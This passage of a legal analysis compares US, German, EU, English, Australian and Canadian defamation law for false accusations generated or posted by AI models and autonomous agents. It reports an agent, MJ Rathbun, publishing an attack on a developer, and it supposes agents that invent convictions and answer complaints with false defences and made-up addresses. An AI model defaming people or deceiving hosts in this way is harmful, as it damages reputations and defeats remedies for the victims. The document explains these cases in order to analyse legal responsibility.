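Some commentators treat the AI as the provider. An article in Reason, for example, describes the chatbot as both the information content provider and the speaker. The definition covers any "person or entity", so they would have to argue that software is an entity. That reading would protect the host, but it could also protect the website owner, who might say he was only a user passing on another provider's information. The roofer would then be left with only the software, which she can't sue. That result is hard to reconcile with the statute's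 purpose. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explains that courts have understood Congress to have protected intermediaries while preserving the liability of a harmful message's original author.

The roofer could argue that nobody provided the post, because software is not an entity and no person or company was responsible for this particular sentence. If that argument succeeded, the third requirement would fail and the host would have no immunity.

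This argument is unlikely to succeed. It would give hosts less protection when an agent produces a falsehood nobody intended than when a person writes one out of spite. Hosts also can't always tell which accounts are run by agents. No American court appears to have decided the point, but a court could avoid the problem by holding the operator partly responsible for what the agent creates.

Even if she won the argument, she would still have to prove the host was at fault, and a host that had never seen the post could hardly have been careless about its truth. The argument would help her mainly if the host had received her court search and ignored it. Accepting it would in effect bring back the liability that *Zeran* rejected, but only for posts by agents.

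### Immunity for text generated by AI

A company whose own model generated an accusation has a much weaker claim to immunity under Section 230 than one that only stored it, mainly because of the statute's wording. A company that trains and runs a model seems to be responsible, at least in part, for creating its output.

During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that Section 230 wouldn't protect AI-generated poetry or polemics, because generating them goes beyond selecting or analysing content. But he was asking a lawyer to assume this for the sake of a question, and the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

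Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it, but Wyden and Cox's view fits the text. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, though Baughman has an interest in it as one of Robby Starbuck's lawyers.

Defenders of wider immunity rely partly on another definition in *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996). An interactive computer service can include an "access software provider", a term that covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or reorganise and translate it. A language model arguably does all of these things with text that other people wrote. The internet lawyer Jess Miers has compared ChatGPT to search engines and autocomplete, which also respond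 to a user's request by predicting what is relevant.

Some older cases support immunity. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a search for a man's name produced a Google extract in which the words "indecency with a child" appeared just before the name of his unrelated lawsuit. Anyone reading quickly might have thought he had committed the crime. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune because it had only shortened and displayed text from someone else's page. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), another appeals court protected Google when its software turned scam locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map.

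Those cases support immunity for software that changes the form of someone else's information, but they don't go as far as protecting software that makes up a new accusation. Three versions of the roofer's problem show the difference:

- A search engine's AI quotes a sentence from the website owner's post, with a link. The false claim came entirely from the post, so the search company should be immune.
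- The AI accurately restates the accusation in new words. The search company created the wording, but the owner's post was the source of everything defamatory in it. Under the material contribution test, the company has a good argument for immunity. A court that concentrated on who wrote the sentence might disagree.
- The post says that a customer accused the roofer of fraud, and the AI summary says that a court convicted her. The search company's software added the conviction, much like the editor who removed the word "not".

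The same approach would work for a model developer. If the owner's agent fed the model a web page that called the roofer a convicted fraudster and the model repeated it, the developer could point to the page's author. If the model invented the conviction, there is no such author, and the developer would have to argue that the accusation came from the owner's request for a post about tradespeople, which isn't very plausible.

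The developers of agent software such as OpenClaw have a better case. They wrote none of the accusation, and their software mostly moves other people's text from one service to another. In *Zango v. Kaspersky Lab* (2009), the Ninth Circuit treated a maker of security software as a provider of an interactive computer service, partly because users' copies connected to its servers for updates. OpenClaw's developers would have to show that their software fits that definition even though it runs on the user's own machine. The roofer would argue that she is suing over a missing approval step, not over anything the developers published. Courts disagree about when to treat a claim like that as one over published content.

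Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune that courts would keep extending Section 230 "as far as possible" to protect platforms, which could take it beyond what its wording suggests. More recent cases make that prediction look doubtful. In July 2026, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection early in lawsuits over generative AI.

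No American court appears to have squarely decided whether Section 230 protects a company from a defamation claim over text its own model generated. Google's motion to dismiss in *Starbuck v. Google* dealt only with damages, publication and actual malice, and Judge Adams's opinion doesn't mention Section 230. OpenAI didn't rely on it in *Walters v. OpenAI* either.

Google may still be able to raise the Section 230 defence later. It may have left the defence out because Starbuck alleges that Google's AI made up both the accusations and their sources, which would leave Google no one else to name as the provider. A loss would also have set an unwelcome precedent for Google, which relies on Section 230 in much of its other business.

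A ruling on Section 230 might come from a case about images rather than libel. In January 2026, Swift described it as unsettled whether a generative model creates content or merely hosts it (*Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, 2026). Two months later, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned photographs of them into sexual images. Miller expected the suit to test the limits of Section 230 (*US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, 2026). A decision would be useful to a libel plaintiff, since both kinds of claim depend on who created the harmful material.

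### Platforms that write or rewrite posts

The most relevant ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta*, is about advertisements. Investors said that ads on Facebook and Instagram had lured them into a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet's blog, 2026) describes one ad in which the businessman Kevin O'Leary appeared to promote a private group for stock tips.

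The investors alleged that Meta had helped to write the ads. An advertiser could enter a message, such as a promise of huge weekly returns, into Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, and its AI would generate many versions with new text and images. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool wouldn't have produced the language without the scammers' ideas, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta". *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the ruling could be read to mean that Section 230 protects model output that copies existing material but not output with new content.

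On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar suit over scam ads. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms spread the ads, but he held that Section 230 protected tools that promoted content the scammers had created. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* compares *Bouck* with *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 case in which another California judge also refused to dismiss claims over Meta's role in scam ads.

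Suppose the website owner's agent submitted a harmless draft about choosing a contractor, and the blogging service's built-in AI writing assistant added the false claim about the roofer's conviction to make the post more dramatic. Under *Bouck*, the blogging service would struggle to claim immunity for that sentence. It would have a much stronger claim to immunity if its AI had only corrected the grammar of an accusation already in the draft.

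*Bouck* is a weaker precedent than it first appears. Seeborg had to accept the investors' allegations as true, and their claims were for fraud and related wrongs, not defamation. He then dismissed the case in June 2026 because a federal securities statute bars certain state-law class actions over false statements connected with stock purchases. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped make the false statements, but the same argument brought their claims within the securities statute.

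The roofer wouldn't face that trap, because showing that the platform made the false statement helps a libel plaintiff. She would still have to prove fault, which *Bouck* also addresses. Seeborg thought that even a quick look at the ads should have raised suspicion. Meta replied that software had reviewed them, and he wrote that Meta couldn't claim ignorance "because it tasked some software program with doing the first pass".

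Eric Goldman's blog criticises Seeborg for dealing so briefly with the difficult issue of when a machine's review gives its owner knowledge. The criticism is fair, particularly if a court wanted to use the passage to establish actual malice, which depends on what a person believed. The passage would be easier to apply in a negligence claim, because a jury can judge a platform's choice to let its AI add accusations to posts and have only another program check them.

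Using AI to moderate posts is different from using it to write them. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a federal court in California held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a platform doesn't lose its immunity by moderating content with generative AI. A host could therefore use a model to find and hold back accusations of crime without becoming liable for posts the model missed.

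Some services both host content and generate it. On X, Grok answers users' questions about other people's posts. Lawfare points out that a platform's immunity becomes less certain when it both distributes content and generates answers about whether that content is authentic. If MJ Rathbun had posted its attack on Shambaugh to X, X would probably have been immune for hosting it. If a reader then asked Grok whether the attack was true, and Grok invented another accusation against Shambaugh, X would have much more trouble arguing that the new accusation came from someone else.

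### An operator who claims to be a user

The website owner might claim immunity himself, because Section 230 protects users as well as providers. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a handyman emailed the editor of a newsletter about stolen art and claimed that a lawyer, Ellen Batzel, owned paintings looted by the Nazis. The editor made small changes and published the email online. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 could protect him if a reasonable person in his position would have thought the handyman sent the email for publication.

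In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's highest court went further and held that a woman who chose to repost another person's article attacking a doctor was immune as a user under Section 230. She could have been liable for libel if she had republished the article in print.

The owner would therefore have a good defence if his agent had copied a stranger's forum post about the roofer word for word, but that defence has limits. In *Chabot v. Frazier* (2025), a Texas defamation case over republished news articles, the court said the protection applies to someone who "merely passively permits" the publication of another's content, according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. An owner who sends out an agent to collect accusations is not very passive, although the woman in *Barrett* was protected without being passive either.

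The person who instructed the agent would find it harder to claim immunity for words that the model generated. He would argue that the developer's model wrote the sentence, which makes the developer the other information content provider, and that he contributed nothing to the false claim of a conviction. The argument is serious because his instructions were innocent and the material contribution test depends on what made the post unlawful.

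But the developer didn't send him an accusation the way the handyman sent an email. The sentence didn't exist until the owner's own agent prompted the model with his instructions and the material it had gathered for him. If the model ran on his computer, he received only a file of numbers from the developer. If he had agreed to check the output, he could hardly say that the developer had supplied it ready for publication.

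The description of an agent as a tool in Amazon's case against Perplexity also weakens the owner's defence, because if the agent is his tool, he used it to create the post as well as to publish it. No court appears to have ruled on this defence, but the roofer should have the stronger argument. If the owner did win, a state law such as California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, wouldn't help the roofer, because Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it.

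MJ Rathbun's operator would face the same objections, and also the objection that their instructions helped to develop the attack on Shambaugh. The operator had told the agent to blog often and to have strong opinions. The more those instructions encouraged attacks on people, the easier this would be to prove.

### Narrower readings in 2026

Courts have recently narrowed Section 230 in other ways, mostly in suits over the design of social media. In the Massachusetts case, the state claimed that Meta had built Instagram to make children use it compulsively, citing constant notifications, endless scrolling, posts that disappear after a day, and rewards that arrive at unpredictable times. It also claimed that Meta had misled the public about safety.

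Meta argued that Section 230 bars any claim over a publisher's editorial choices, including how and when it shows people content. In April 2026 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court unanimously rejected that argument. It held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable both for distributing information and for its content. The state's design claims didn't depend on what any particular post said, and its deception claims were about Meta's own statements.

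*With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, sharply criticizes the court for interpreting a 1996 statute from scratch despite more than a thousand earlier decisions. It takes this as a sign that the court was reasoning towards the result it wanted.

The ruling does very little for someone suing a host over defamation. A libel claim is about both distribution and content, and the court used defamation law to explain publisher liability. The post's content harmed the roofer, even if she describes her case as one about design and complains that the host lets agents open accounts without naming a human or labelling their posts. The Massachusetts court also noted that immunity doesn't depend on what a plaintiff calls the claim. In *Doe v. Backpage.com* (2016), another court treated a website's policy of allowing anonymous posts as an editorial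 choice that Section 230 protected.

*Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 decision, may be more useful to Shambaugh. A mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended to the girl. As Mass Law Blog explains, the Third Circuit held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech and therefore fell outside Section 230. If a platform's algorithm had pushed the attack on Shambaugh to thousands of people, he could argue that the platform was responsible for promoting it. Seeborg's ruling in *Suddeth* weighs against that argument. Shambaugh would also have to show that the platform was at fault for promoting a false statement.

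In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit also made Section 230 less useful to platforms. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, reports that the court held in *California v. Meta* that a platform can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it immunity. According to Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, the court treated the statute as a defence against liability rather than a right to avoid being sued. The Massachusetts court had taken the opposite view on that point and allowed Meta to appeal early.

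This matters more for AI-generated text than for ordinary hosting. A judge will usually dismiss a libel claim over a user's post at the start, so the host has nothing to appeal. But a judge who isn't sure whether a platform's AI helped write the post may let the case continue, as in *Bouck*. In federal courts within the Ninth Circuit, the platform would have to pay for gathering evidence and perhaps a trial before it could appeal on immunity. A small hosting company might settle with the roofer even if it expected to win eventually.

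Meta asked the US Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the Massachusetts decision, as MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reports. Meta's earlier *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in a Nevada case, concerns what it means to treat a service as a publisher. No decision on either request appears to have been reported.

Neither *Anderson* nor any of these 2026 rulings against Meta was about defamation. The appeals decisions on defamation, including *Zeran*, *Jones* and *Batzel*, still strongly protect a host that merely stores what someone else's agent has written.

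## Publishers and hosts under European, English and Commonwealth law

A blogging service that ignores the roofer's proof that an accusation is false can be liable in the European Union but still immune in the United States. The website owner is also worse off in Europe. A German court can order him to stop publishing the accusation and an English court can award damages for it, both without proof that he was careless.

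### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The most detailed European judgment on false AI text concerns two related publishing companies in Munich, one of which runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the shop's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also accused the companies of luring customers into subscription traps, demanding money customers had already paid, and often changing names to avoid being traced. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, mentioned neither publisher.

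The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address, so the lawyers used its online form. On 10 February, a search still produced much the same accusations. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court prohibited Google from repeating most of them, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

German law distinguishes between a *direct interferer*, who violates someone's rights itself, and an *indirect interferer*, who contributes to another's violation. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, explains that courts have long put ordinary search engines in the second group, so they have to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich court put Google in the first group because it considered the AI Overviews to be Google's own content. It had three main reasons:

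- **Google's AI wrote a new text.** It answered the question, arranged the material under its own headings and advised readers what to do. Google had introduced the AI and was the only one with influence over its algorithms.
- **The accusations weren't in the sources.** None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the businesses named in the overview. The court gave this the most weight.
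- **The publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue.** The linked sites had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim would have no remedy against a falsehood that took some investigation to expose.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German law can hold a publisher liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview was also complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also said the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

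Because the publishers had complained, the court left open whether Google had to check a particular overview without a complaint. But it refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations, since Google could compare the overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

The publishers lost on two statements. The first was that they worked with a debt collection company. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown it was false. The second, that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, didn't appear in either overview. At most, readers might infer it. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs and each publisher 10%.

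Google had to show that the more damaging factual claims were true, and a few complaints on review sites weren't enough. In the United States, the plaintiff would normally have to prove them false.

Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported that Google announced in June that it would appeal. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported. The judgment grants only interim relief, and German procedure doesn't allow such cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court. A different case may get there, as Vetrugno reports that an appeals court in Hamm recognised a similar duty under unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal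 to the Federal Court.

### Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of AI Overviews. A perfume distributor had sued Google because its AI responded to requests for cheap imitations by listing imitations alongside the trade-marked originals. In LG Berlin II (2026), the court held that an ordinary user would recognise the text as a new format for search results and wouldn't expect Google to create its own content. It also found that Google had no decisive influence over the text's content.

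The second finding is hard to accept. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* points out that the provider chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers appear on the page. The two rulings are easier to reconcile on their facts. The Berlin case was about trade marks and competition, and the AI had apparently summarised the shops' pages fairly accurately. In Munich, the AI had invented the damaging connection. But the courts disagree about what readers think they are reading, and the Munich appeal may have to address that.

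The Berlin ruling would be of little help to an agent's operator, because people expect a blog to contain what its owner has chosen to publish, even if they expect a search engine to show them other people's material.

PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* describes a case that a Frankfurt court considered in September 2025. Plastic surgeons complained that an AI Overview about penis enlargement suggested that surgeons cut through the organ itself. The court accepted that a false overview could break the competition rules for dominant companies. But it dismissed the application because the overview's next lines explained that surgeons only loosen the ligaments, so the overview as a whole was "ultimately not false".

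The competition claim is no use against the website owner, who doesn't dominate any market, but the Frankfurt court's reading of the text could still matter. Together with the Munich ruling, it suggests that a correction can make up for a misleading sentence only if it appears in the same text. MJ Rathbun's separate apology to Shambaugh would therefore be little help to the agent's operator.

Two weeks after the Frankfurt decision, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Grok had falsely claimed in a public post on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court based the order on Campact's personality rights, the part of German law that protects reputation. Other people on X could read the claim, which makes it closer to an agent's post than a private chatbot answer would be. But xAI had trained the model and also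 ran the Grok account, so the order doesn't show how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and a separate operator.

### An agent's operator in Germany

Suppose the roofer and the website owner both live in Munich. The accusation appeared on the owner's blog, in new words, and no other source had made it, so the court could easily treat it as his content. The Munich reasoning that Google controlled its algorithms fits him less well, because he only rents a model from someone else. But he chose the agent's task, gave it his login and can delete the post, and a court would hardly need to know how the model works to hold him responsible for his blog.

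She could then get an injunction without proving fault, even if the website owner had deleted the post. Google had argued that its AI no longer produced the contested text, but the Munich court found that the text might return and that Google hadn't signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it did. The website owner would likewise have to sign such an undertaking or risk a court order. Either would make him responsible for ensuring that an unpredictable agent didn't repeat the claim. A fine for breaking the order does require fault, but he would struggle to deny fault if he had left the agent running without checking what it wrote about her.

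To recover damages for lost contracts under section 823 of the German Civil Code, however, the roofer would have to show that he acted intentionally or negligently. Her claim would raise much the same question as an American negligence suit, namely whether he should have read the draft. A German public figure would face that question too, since Germany has no equivalent of the actual malice rule.

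The Munich ruling could also weaken an operator's defence that the agent only expressed an opinion. The court classified the claim about dubious practices as an opinion but found it unlawful, mainly because it rested on a false connection with other businesses. The court also gave the opinion less protection because an algorithm had produced it and it didn't express any person's conviction. Most of the attack on Shambaugh was opinion about his motives, and in Germany an operator who never read that opinion could hardly call it a sincere belief. But the court treated the opinion's algorithmic origin as one factor in a balancing exercise, and Shambaugh would have a much better case where the opinion depended on a false fact, as with the charge of hypocrisy.

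A developer that only supplied the model would probably be at most an indirect interferer, which the Munich judgment defines as someone who deliberately contributed to the violation, including by supporting another person's act, and who had the legal power to prevent it. The developer would therefore have little to do until the roofer complained. A court might then expect it to block the accusation if the owner still used the developer's servers.

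The judges also called Google the "provider" of its AI within the meaning of the EU's AI Act. Under that law, a provider is the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, which fits a developer better than the website owner. The remark carries limited weight because the court held that the AI Act didn't govern the publishers' claim.

### The EU's hosting exemption

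The website owner's blog may sit on a commercial blogging service. Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content that a user provides as long as it doesn't know about the content. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge, it must remove the post or block access promptly. Article 8 prevents governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

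The exemption covers information from a "recipient of the service", which the Act defines as a natural or legal person. An agent is neither, but the website owner is the service's customer and the agent used his account, so the post should count as his. The Munich court refused Google the exemption because Google had done more than host other people's content. The blogging service would be in the same position if its own AI assistant had added the accusation.

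Moltbook is a harder case because a host can lose the exemption by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. Moltbook sends agents instructions to take part, but it doesn't learn from doing so what they will write about a roofer. It would be much closer to an active role if it sent them topics and the names of people to discuss.

The roofer's complaint has to be specific. Article 16 requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content electronically. A report gives the host knowledge if a careful host could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A report that only says "This post is a lie" probably won't meet that test, but one with a link to the post, the exact sentence and an official certificate showing no convictions probably will.

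Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already set out what a host should do when the answer is less clear, in a 2011 case about a blog on Google's Blogspot service. It held that the host should normally forward a specific complaint to the blogger. If the blogger doesn't answer in a reasonable time, the host must delete the post. If the blogger gives a substantial reply, the host must ask the complainant for evidence.

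That procedure assumes a person will answer. An agent that handles its operator's email could send the host a confident, detailed and false defence within a minute. The roofer would then have to produce more evidence. She could disprove a claim that she has a criminal conviction, but someone accused of bad motives might find the accusation much harder to disprove. Hosts would do well to ask for documents, not just an explanation, when an account's owner defends an accusation.

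Even when the exemption protects a host from damages, Article 6(4) allows a court to order the host to end or prevent a violation. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), decided under the previous rules, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order the removal of identical posts and of posts with an equivalent meaning, provided the host didn't have to assess each one itself. Such an order is useful against an agent that repeats an accusation in slightly different words, but it wouldn't cover a new accusation.

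### Russmedia and personal data

The Court of Justice weakened the exemption in *X v Russmedia Digital* on 2 December 2025. On a Romanian online marketplace, an unknown person had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace deleted it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. That quick response would have been a strong defence under the ordinary hosting rules.

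The Court held that the marketplace was a *controller* of the woman's data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), meaning that it helped to decide why and how the data were used. One reason was that its terms allowed it to copy, distribute and modify advertisements for its own purposes. It therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser was the person described. If not, it had to refuse the advertisement unless that person had explicitly consented or another exception applied. It also had to take steps to prevent such advertisements from being copied. The hosting exemption didn't excuse it from any of these duties.

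*Russmedia* concerned the exemption in the older E-Commerce Directive, but the Digital Services Act also leaves data protection law intact, so the reasoning probably applies under that Act too. It is less clear how far the reasoning extends beyond marketplaces. A blogging service that only stores files and claims no right to reuse them has a better argument that it isn't a controller.

The roofer would also have difficulty relying on *Russmedia*, because the duty it imposes to check before publication concerns the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as information about health, sex life, religion or political opinions. Criminal convictions come under Article 10, which also restricts their use. She could argue that a conviction deserves the same protection, but the Court didn't decide that. The judgment would help her more directly if the agent had invented an illness or an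 affair.

If courts extend *Russmedia* to blogs and social networks, agents would be a problem for those services. A host can't check whether the author is the person described unless it knows who the author is. It might have to hold back sensitive posts from an anonymous account until someone identified themselves, which would also affect human whistleblowers and people writing about abuse.

Data protection law also gives victims a claim against whoever generated or published the false statement. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people ask for correction or erasure. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. An earlier noyb complaint in Austria concerned a wrong date of birth.

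These rights are available only to living people, which is why the Munich court didn't apply the GDPR to the publishers. The GDPR gives an individual such as the roofer one real advantage in a damages claim: once she shows a breach and resulting harm, the controller has to prove that it wasn't responsible, rather than her having to prove fault. A website owner who publishes to the whole internet can't rely on the exception for purely personal activities. He might rely on the protection for journalism, but his argument would be weak if the conviction was invented and unchecked.

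### English libel and the unread post

English law has long held publishers liable for defamation they didn't intend. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a humorous story about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones who was in Dieppe with a woman who wasn't his wife. The writer and editor said they had invented him. A real barrister named Artemus Jones sued, friends testified that they had thought the story was about him, and the House of Lords upheld an award of £1,750. A website owner whose agent invents a conviction for a real roofer has even less of an excuse, because the post gives her name and trade.

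The English roofer wouldn't have to prove that the accusation was false either. Under section 2 of the Defamation Act 2013, which applies in England and Wales, truth is a defence that the publisher has to prove.

Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, the claimant must prove that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. A business that trades for profit must show serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the statement's actual effect, not only on the meaning of its words, though a court can draw inferences from the number and kind of readers. Evidence that two customers cancelled after reading about a fraud conviction would be good evidence of harm, but a claim would fail if only a search engine's software had visited the post.

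Shambaugh would find this requirement harder to meet. Many people read the attack, but most of the comments he saw didn't take the agent's side. An English court might conclude that the affair had embarrassed the agent's operator more than it had harmed Shambaugh.

An English defendant's state of mind matters mainly in the defences, where the lack of a human author tends to hurt the operator. This is almost the reverse of the American actual malice rule. Two defences in the 2013 Act illustrate the problem:

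- **Honest opinion.** Under section 3, the publisher loses this defence if the claimant shows that he didn't hold the opinion. If someone else was the author, he loses it if he knew or ought to have known that the author didn't hold it. An operator who never read the attack on Shambaugh didn't hold its opinions, and he ought to know that software has none.
- **Publication in the public interest.** Under section 4, the publisher must have reasonably believed that publishing *the statement* was in the public interest. An operator might believe that his agent's blog was valuable in general. He would struggle to show any belief about a sentence he had never seen.

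No English court appears to have applied either defence to an agent's post. A judge might extend the first defence to such a post by asking whether an honest person could have held the opinion, which is already part of the test. But the wording favours the claimant, and the operator could keep both defences by reading the draft.

Ignorance does help an operator who makes an *offer of amends* under the Defamation Act 1996, which means offering a correction, an apology and compensation. If the claimant accepts, courts often reduce the damages substantially. If she refuses, the offer is a complete defence unless the operator knew or had reason to believe that the statement was about her and was both false and defamatory. Courts have interpreted this exception narrowly, so carelessness alone doesn't trigger it. The operator could therefore limit his losses by admitting the mistake quickly.

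Developers have better defences. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), a judge held that an internet provider wasn't a publisher merely because it carried the words, since publishing required knowing involvement in the publication of those particular words. That reasoning applies well to a framework developer whose software runs on someone else's computer, but less obviously to a company whose model generated the sentence. Such a company might try section 1 of the 1996 Act, which protects someone who isn't the author, editor or commercial publisher, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe they were contributing to a defamatory publication. Whether a model's developer is the "author" of its output is an open question. The Act defines an author as the originator of a statement, which could count against the company that trained the model.

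### An anonymous agent under section 5

Section 5 of the 2013 Act gives the "operator" of a website a separate defence if it shows that it didn't post the statement. "Operator" here means the hosting platform, not the person running the agent. The platform loses this defence if the claimant doesn't have enough information to sue whoever posted the statement, she has sent a proper notice of complaint, and the platform has failed to follow the steps set out in regulations.

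If the agent is the website owner's tool, he posted the accusation himself and can't use section 5 for his own blog. The company that hosts the blog can use it, even if it ignores the roofer's complaint, because his name is on the site and she could sue him.

Now suppose that an agent like MJ Rathbun attacks an English programmer on a blogging service, and nobody knows who runs it. The programmer's notice must identify the post, explain what is wrong with it and confirm that he doesn't have enough information to sue the poster. The service must then do the following to keep its defence:

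1. Within 48 hours, it forwards the complaint to the poster. If it has no means of contacting the poster, it removes the post within the same period.
2. The poster has until the end of the fifth day after that to reply.
3. If there is no proper reply, the service removes the post within 48 hours.
4. If the poster objects to removal, they must give the service their full name and postal address, and state whether the service may pass them on. The post can then stay up, and the service tells the programmer.

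The service has to follow the procedure whether a court considers the agent's operator to be "the person who posted" or finds that no person did, because the programmer can't identify anyone in either case.

If the agent's operator ignores the email, the post comes down in about a week. But the procedure works badly if the agent replies, because the agent has no postal address and can easily invent one. The service can disregard details that a reasonable website operator would consider obviously false, such as a street that doesn't exist, but it doesn't have to check a common name at an ordinary address in Leeds. The programmer could then go to court for the name and find that the agent had made it up, while the post stayed online and the service kept its defence.

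If an agent reposts an accusation, and the service has already removed substantially the same statement by the same poster after two earlier complaints, the service must remove the new post within 48 hours without asking the poster.

A service that misses a step isn't automatically liable. It can still rely on the 1996 Act or on Britain's retained version of the EU hosting rules, although both protections are much weaker after a clear complaint. In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the Court of Appeal thought that Google might have become a publisher of comments on its Blogger service by leaving them up after notice, much like someone who leaves a libel on their noticeboard. Section 10 of the 2013 Act generally stops a claimant from suing a secondary publisher if it is reasonably practicable to sue the author, editor or main publisher, but that may not be practicable when the agent is anonymous.

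### Australia and Canada

Australian law defines publication especially broadly. In *Fairfax Media Publications v Voller* (2021), Dylan Voller sued news companies over comments that members of the public had left under stories on their Facebook pages. Although the companies hadn't written the comments or known about them, the High Court held that they were publishers because they had encouraged and facilitated the comments by creating the pages and posting the stories. To be publishers, they didn't need to intend or know of any defamatory content.

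By that standard, the website owner clearly published the post about the roofer. He gave software a subject and a blog, which involves him far more than opening a Facebook page to comments. The judgment could also apply to a platform such as Moltbook, which invites agents to post.

State and territory reforms have since softened *Voller* for intermediaries, beginning with New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory in July 2024. A *digital intermediary* has a defence if it offers an accessible way to complain and, within seven days of receiving a valid complaint, takes reasonable steps to prevent access to the material. Unlike section 5 of the English Act, the defence doesn't depend on whether the victim can identify the poster. The Australian rule is simpler when the poster is an anonymous agent, because the platform risks losing its defence if it leaves the post online, whatever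 the agent says by email. The defence isn't available to the author, originator or poster of the material, so the website owner couldn't use it for his own agent's work.

Canada hasn't adopted a general hosting defence like either of these. Its common-law courts presume that a defamatory statement is false and harmful, and the plaintiff doesn't need to prove fault or meet a general serious harm requirement. In *Grant v Torstar* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada created a defence of responsible communication on matters of public interest, but the publisher must have tried diligently to verify the accusation. An operator who let an agent publish posts without reading them first would find it very hard to show that diligence.

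A Canadian host's liability depends largely on what it knew and could control. In *Pritchard v Van Nes* (2016), a British Columbia court held a woman liable for Facebook posts implying that her neighbour was a danger to children. It held her liable for her friends' replies as well, because she knew about them and could have deleted them. She had also provoked the replies, so the case is stronger authority against someone who runs a page than against a company that only stores it. It would be a useful precedent against an operator who saw his agent's post and left it up.

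### Operators, developers and hosts compared

| Party | United States | Germany | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Liable if negligent; a public figure must prove actual malice | A court can order him to stop without fault; damages require fault | Liable without proof of fault if the post causes serious harm and no defence applies |
| Model developer that only sells access | Unclear whether it publishes anything; design claims face several obstacles | Probably has to act only after a complaint | Unclear whether it is an author or publisher; a careful developer may have a defence until it receives a complaint |
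| Host that only stores the post | Almost always immune, even after a complaint | Protected until it knows of the illegal post, then must act promptly; data protection law may require more | Usually protected if the claimant can identify the poster; otherwise it should follow the section 5 procedure |

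## Identifying the operator and enforcing a judgment

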